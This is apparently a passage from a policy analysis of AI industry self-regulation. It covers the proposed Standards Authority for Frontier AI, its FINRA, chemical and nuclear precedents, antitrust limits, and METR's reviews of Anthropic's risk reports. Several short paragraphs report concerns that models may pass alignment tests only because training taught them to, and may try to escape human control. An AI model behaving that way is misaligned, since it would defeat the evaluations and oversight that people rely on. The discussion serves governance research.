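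Competition also affects whose rules other companies copy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued for a "race to the top", in which one company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says this is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. If so, a lab has to stay ahead of the companies it hopes to influence. A lab that falls behind might lose followers even if its safety rules are just as good. Under the satellite model, it would lose them only if it also lost its power to punish.

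The differences in exit affect how to detect dissatisfaction. Political scientists can count how often MPs vote against their party, because most rebels remain members. A developer that openly breaks a leading lab's terms may lose access to the model, and one that dislikes a copied rule can just delete it, so there may be few open rebellions to count. Departures and gaps between the written rules and actual practice would be better evidence of how satisfied followers are.

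### How visible is compliance?

Visibility seems to affect party unity even among politicians, who do much of their work in public. Van Vonno cites Hug's 2010 study of the Swiss parliament, which found that parties were more united on votes where the parliament automatically published each member's choice. These included final votes and votes on urgent matters, so their importance may explain part of the difference. Some Dutch parties extend discipline beyond votes by requiring their MPs to clear parliamentary questions with the leadership or the weekly party meeting.

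Even a leading lab that cooperates with its evaluators is hard to check. In its August report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which its models act on aims it did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

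Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

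Evaluators with more access still could not be sure whether Anthropic's models had reached a threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

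Part of the difficulty is that nobody has agreed on what to measure. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for testing whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. Companies also rarely make safety claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and a claim is no easier to check when a follower copies it.

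Smaller followers receive less scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside developers, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A small developer may not have a team that writes detailed risk reports for outsiders to review.

METR agreed that Anthropic's risk was low mostly because of what its models could not yet do, and the same argument would apply more strongly to a weaker model. So an outsider could test a small developer's released model and reasonably conclude that it was not very dangerous. But those tests would not show what the developer would have done if the model had crossed a threshold.

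In the earlier illustrative example, real obedience was worthwhile only if the chance of discovery and punishment was above 0.75. The chance seems unlikely to be anywhere near that high for a small developer whose internal testing no outsider examines. For now, the rules most likely to affect such a company's behavior are those a leading lab can enforce through its own model, for example by having it refuse dangerous requests.

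## Would a standards body founded by the leading labs make compliance last?

A standards body could make it easier to check whether developers follow the leading lab's standards, but without legal backing it would struggle to keep them complying. In September 2026, news reports described a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. Brokers obey FINRA because the law requires them to join and a government agency supervises it, but SAFA would start without mandatory membership or government supervision.

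### From a federal plan to a private one

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* described an American organisation under federal oversight, which would design tests and run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. A frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. ITPro found it unclear why foreign companies would submit to the tests, since the only reason Hassabis gave was access to the American market. That reason is strong only for companies with many American customers.

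The federal version then stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft White House order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, a Chinese financial journalist, adds in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The White House told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Both accounts draw on the same American report, which relied on unnamed sources.

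The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs were already discussing the body before Anthropic's chief executive published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the labs would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

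SAFA's planned tasks, as 李 lists them, are to:

- support testing by outsiders before a developer deploys a model
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the labs' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

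Membership was also undecided. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set that threshold itself, so a body founded by three companies would decide which of their competitors its rules covered.

The possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Famous leaders could give SAFA some political weight but no legal powers.

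The most detailed accounts date from late September, and there is no clear sign that SAFA had opened by early December 2026.

### What gives FINRA its force

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that resigns or is expelled generally has to stop dealing with the public, so it can't avoid a rule by leaving.

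The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and firms can appeal to it against FINRA's punishments. Besides protecting investors, this oversight protects firms from FINRA. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. American courts may therefore be reluctant to let a private body close a business without a public agency checking its decision.

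Hassabis's proposal was closer to FINRA than the plan that followed it.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to take part? | Yes, by law | Yes, to deploy a frontier model in the US | Membership undecided, with no legal duty to join |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The federal government | No government body |
| What happens to a company that fails? | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | It cannot deploy the model in the US | Not set out |

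Compulsory membership makes *L*, the loss from punishment in the staying condition, very large. It also removes most of the outside option, because a firm that leaves cannot run the same business elsewhere in the country. SAFA's audits could raise *q*, the chance that someone discovers and punishes a violation, but a developer that found the audits too strict could leave.

Both terms matter, as the earlier illustrative numbers show. Real obedience was worth 1 to the follower, while compliance on paper was worth 4 before any punishment because it kept the benefits of association and avoided most of the burden of obeying.

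| Design | Chance of discovery and punishment | Loss if punished | Value of compliance on paper | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few audits | 0.2 | 4 | 3.2 | Compliance on paper |
| Thorough audits, voluntary membership | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | Compliance on paper |
| Thorough audits, compulsory membership | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | Real obedience |

Better audits make cheating less attractive, but in this example they are not enough unless the punishment also grows. A voluntary body could raise *L* without a law if large customers, insurers or government buyers required its certificate. A small developer that sells mainly to banks might lose most of its business without one.

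Congress could also give SAFA's work legal force without creating a new FINRA. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large frontier developers to have independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. If such a law accepted auditors certified by SAFA, developers could no longer safely ignore SAFA's standards. The founding labs would then have shaped a legal duty for their rivals, which is a reason to have a public agency approve the auditors.

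### Chemical makers without sanctions

The American chemical industry tried voluntary rules after a 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. In the programme's first years, they mainly reported on their own progress, without outside inspectors to check them.

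King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic chemical releases that thousands of American plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, so that a large plant would not look dirty merely because it made more.

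Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

This is good evidence of compliance on paper, since companies could gain the reputation with less effort than real improvement would have required. But the companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the comparison missed. Toxic releases also measure only part of what the programme covered. A company might have improved its emergency planning without reducing its pollution.

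The result suggests that an early rush of AI developers to join SAFA would be weak evidence that it works. A follower with weak safety practices might be especially keen to join, because it has the most to gain from sharing the leading labs' reputation. A follower that had no part in writing the rules may also feel less obliged to follow them, although King and Lenox did not test this. If SAFA relied on members' own reports, their compliance might not improve.

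### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

American nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and all of them joined. INPO inspected the plants with teams that included experienced staff from other operators. It graded each plant and told chief executives how theirs compared with the rest.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) studied how this worked. The operators were hostages in the sense that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them, so a well-run company had a reason to care about a badly run one. Rees thought that pressure from other executives mattered a great deal, but that it worked partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, backed INPO and could shut a plant down.

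The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC depended on each other. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the company did not act decisively until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left in 1988.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO may deserve much of the credit, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. Every operator belonged to INPO, so researchers could not make the kind of comparison between members and outsiders that King and Lenox made.

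INPO's history is encouraging for companies that did not write the original rules. Inspectors applied the same standards to every operator, and staff from one company could learn from a visit to another. A small AI developer could benefit in the same way if SAFA's auditors explained how other developers had solved a problem.

Nuclear companies, though, mostly supplied electricity in their own territories and took few customers from each other, whereas AI developers compete directly. A follower might refuse to let a competitor's engineers inspect an unreleased model, so SAFA would need inspectors who do not work for its members. A nuclear operator also could not move its plant away from the NRC, but an AI developer can build on a model from another country. SAFA has no equivalent of the NRC to step in when persuasion fails.

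### The case for common tests and auditors

Supporters expect SAFA to replace each lab's private judgement with tests whose results outsiders can compare. At present, a follower can adopt a leading lab's capability threshold without knowing which test to run or what score should cause concern. A common test would settle both questions. If two companies ran it the same way, customers could also see which model had the stronger safeguards, which they can rarely tell from the companies' differently worded frameworks.

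Common tests would save small developers a lot of work too. A company that builds medical software may have no biosecurity specialists, but it could hire a certified auditor to test whether its model helps people make weapons. Certification might also attract new firms to auditing, which would ease the shortage of evaluators.

Hassabis wanted the industry to provide most of the money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as writing that funding would have to be "substantial" to attract talented staff and pay for large-scale testing. Industry funding is a reasonable way to pay for expensive work, but it gives the largest contributors influence over the budget. FINRA also depends on its members' fees, but the SEC acts as a check on it. SAFA could reduce the problem by fixing contributions several years ahead, so that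 a founder could not cut its payment after a bad audit.

A single set of rules would also change how downward following works. When Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026, other developers could keep their own wording, and several did. If SAFA loosened a shared rule, it would change for every member on the same day. But a lab under commercial pressure could not loosen the shared rule alone. Whether the rules weakened would depend on how many members had to approve a change, and the reports do not describe SAFA's voting rules.

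### Who writes the rules?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails. In a blog post on 13 September, which The Straits Times quoted, he wrote that the real disagreement was about who drafts them, who has a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

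Cohere has a commercial interest in the question. It competes with the labs for business customers, and stricter common rules would probably burden it more than most developers, because its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve in the study by Stelling and colleagues. This doesn't make his objection wrong, and the founders have commercial interests too.

The effect on small companies would depend partly on the cost of an audit. If a full audit costs $2 million, that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. A rule adopted for good safety reasons could therefore unintentionally drive out small developers. The obvious remedy is to require thorough audits only of models above a capability threshold, so that a small company with a weak model pays for little more than a basic test.

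Open-weight developers can't monitor or filter the requests that people send to a downloaded copy, however much they spend, so a rule that required monitoring after release would in effect prohibit open weights. This might be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but if the model mainly translates documents, the rule would protect the founders' business far more than the public. SAFA could avoid much of the dispute by requiring a level of safety without prescribing the method, though a very capable open-weight model might still be unable to reach that level.

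李 reports concerns among critics of the plan that SAFA could create this kind of barrier by keeping competitors, particularly open-model developers, out of the writing of standards. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, worried that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about a risk by creating a new organisation without solving the problem.

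Meta's position is less clear. Zuckerberg opposed the draft order for a federal body, and the planners did not expect to assess Meta's models at first. Leaving Meta out would reduce its burden but keep one of the largest developers outside the rules. If Meta later released a very capable model, SAFA would have to persuade it to accept standards it had not helped write.

Huang disputes the danger itself, not just who should write the rules. At a conference on 14 September he called recent warnings about AI "irresponsible" and said the idea that it could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". If he is right, new rules against that danger are unnecessary whoever writes them. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every large developer, so a slower race would probably hurt its sales. His objection also doesn't apply to all of SAFA's work, since cyberattacks and stolen models are problems even if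 human extinction is far-fetched.

Smaller developers could get seats on SAFA's board. FINRA lets its small firms elect three of the board's governors, and public members outnumber industry members. East Germany's satellite parties also had fixed seats, but these gave them almost no influence on policy. To influence policy, small AI developers would need to choose their own representatives and, together with independent members, have enough votes to defeat a proposal from the founders.

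### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares an agreement's harm to competition with its benefits. A shared form for reporting incidents would be fairly easy to defend. An agreement by three leading labs to hold back any model that fails a test would be riskier, because it can resemble a deal to limit supply.

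A safety motive may not be enough to protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. An antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a reason to doubt that agencies are allowed to trade competition for safety.

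Antitrust uncertainty already discourages cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter it. The forum includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI but no start-ups, which have fewer lawyers to advise them on what they may discuss.

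U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to create an exemption. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and help each other deal with listed dangers, including biological weapons and AI that evades human control. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release, provided they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

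Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that reducing these risks was their "exclusive purpose", which the bill defines as allowing other purposes to play no more than an insubstantial part. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if their agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

The Just Security article comes from people who had developed an earlier version of the proposal, so it is hardly neutral. It cites cybersecurity, where companies hesitated to share information about attacks even after the government issued reassuring guidance in 2014, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. That precedent fits the bill's first part better than its second, because a coordinated delay deliberately keeps a product off the market, which a warning about an attack rarely does.

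Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Most experts in the Chamber's survey also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought an ordinary standards organisation might be able to deal with safety under existing law, which is the most encouraging view for SAFA.

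*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. But in mid-November the Chamber's experts were still discussing an exemption as something Congress might create.

Even if the Schiff-Banks bill became law, it would not give SAFA anything like FINRA's power over companies that refuse to join. If the founders agreed that Google's cloud business would deny computing power to any developer that failed an audit, that would look like a boycott, and the bill's protection for sharing information and assistance expressly excludes boycotts. The bill's protection for agreements to limit AI development or release has no such exclusion, so the founders might try to defend the refusal under it. They would then have to prove that weakening a competitor was no more than an insubstantial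 part of their purpose.

Small developers might also struggle to object in time. The bill would exempt the companies' notices to the Justice Department from public disclosure, so a follower could be affected by an agreement it hadn't seen. It could still sue over conduct the bill didn't protect, but it would first have to learn what the larger companies had agreed. Requiring the department to publish a summary, with security details removed, would give followers a chance to object before the restriction took effect.
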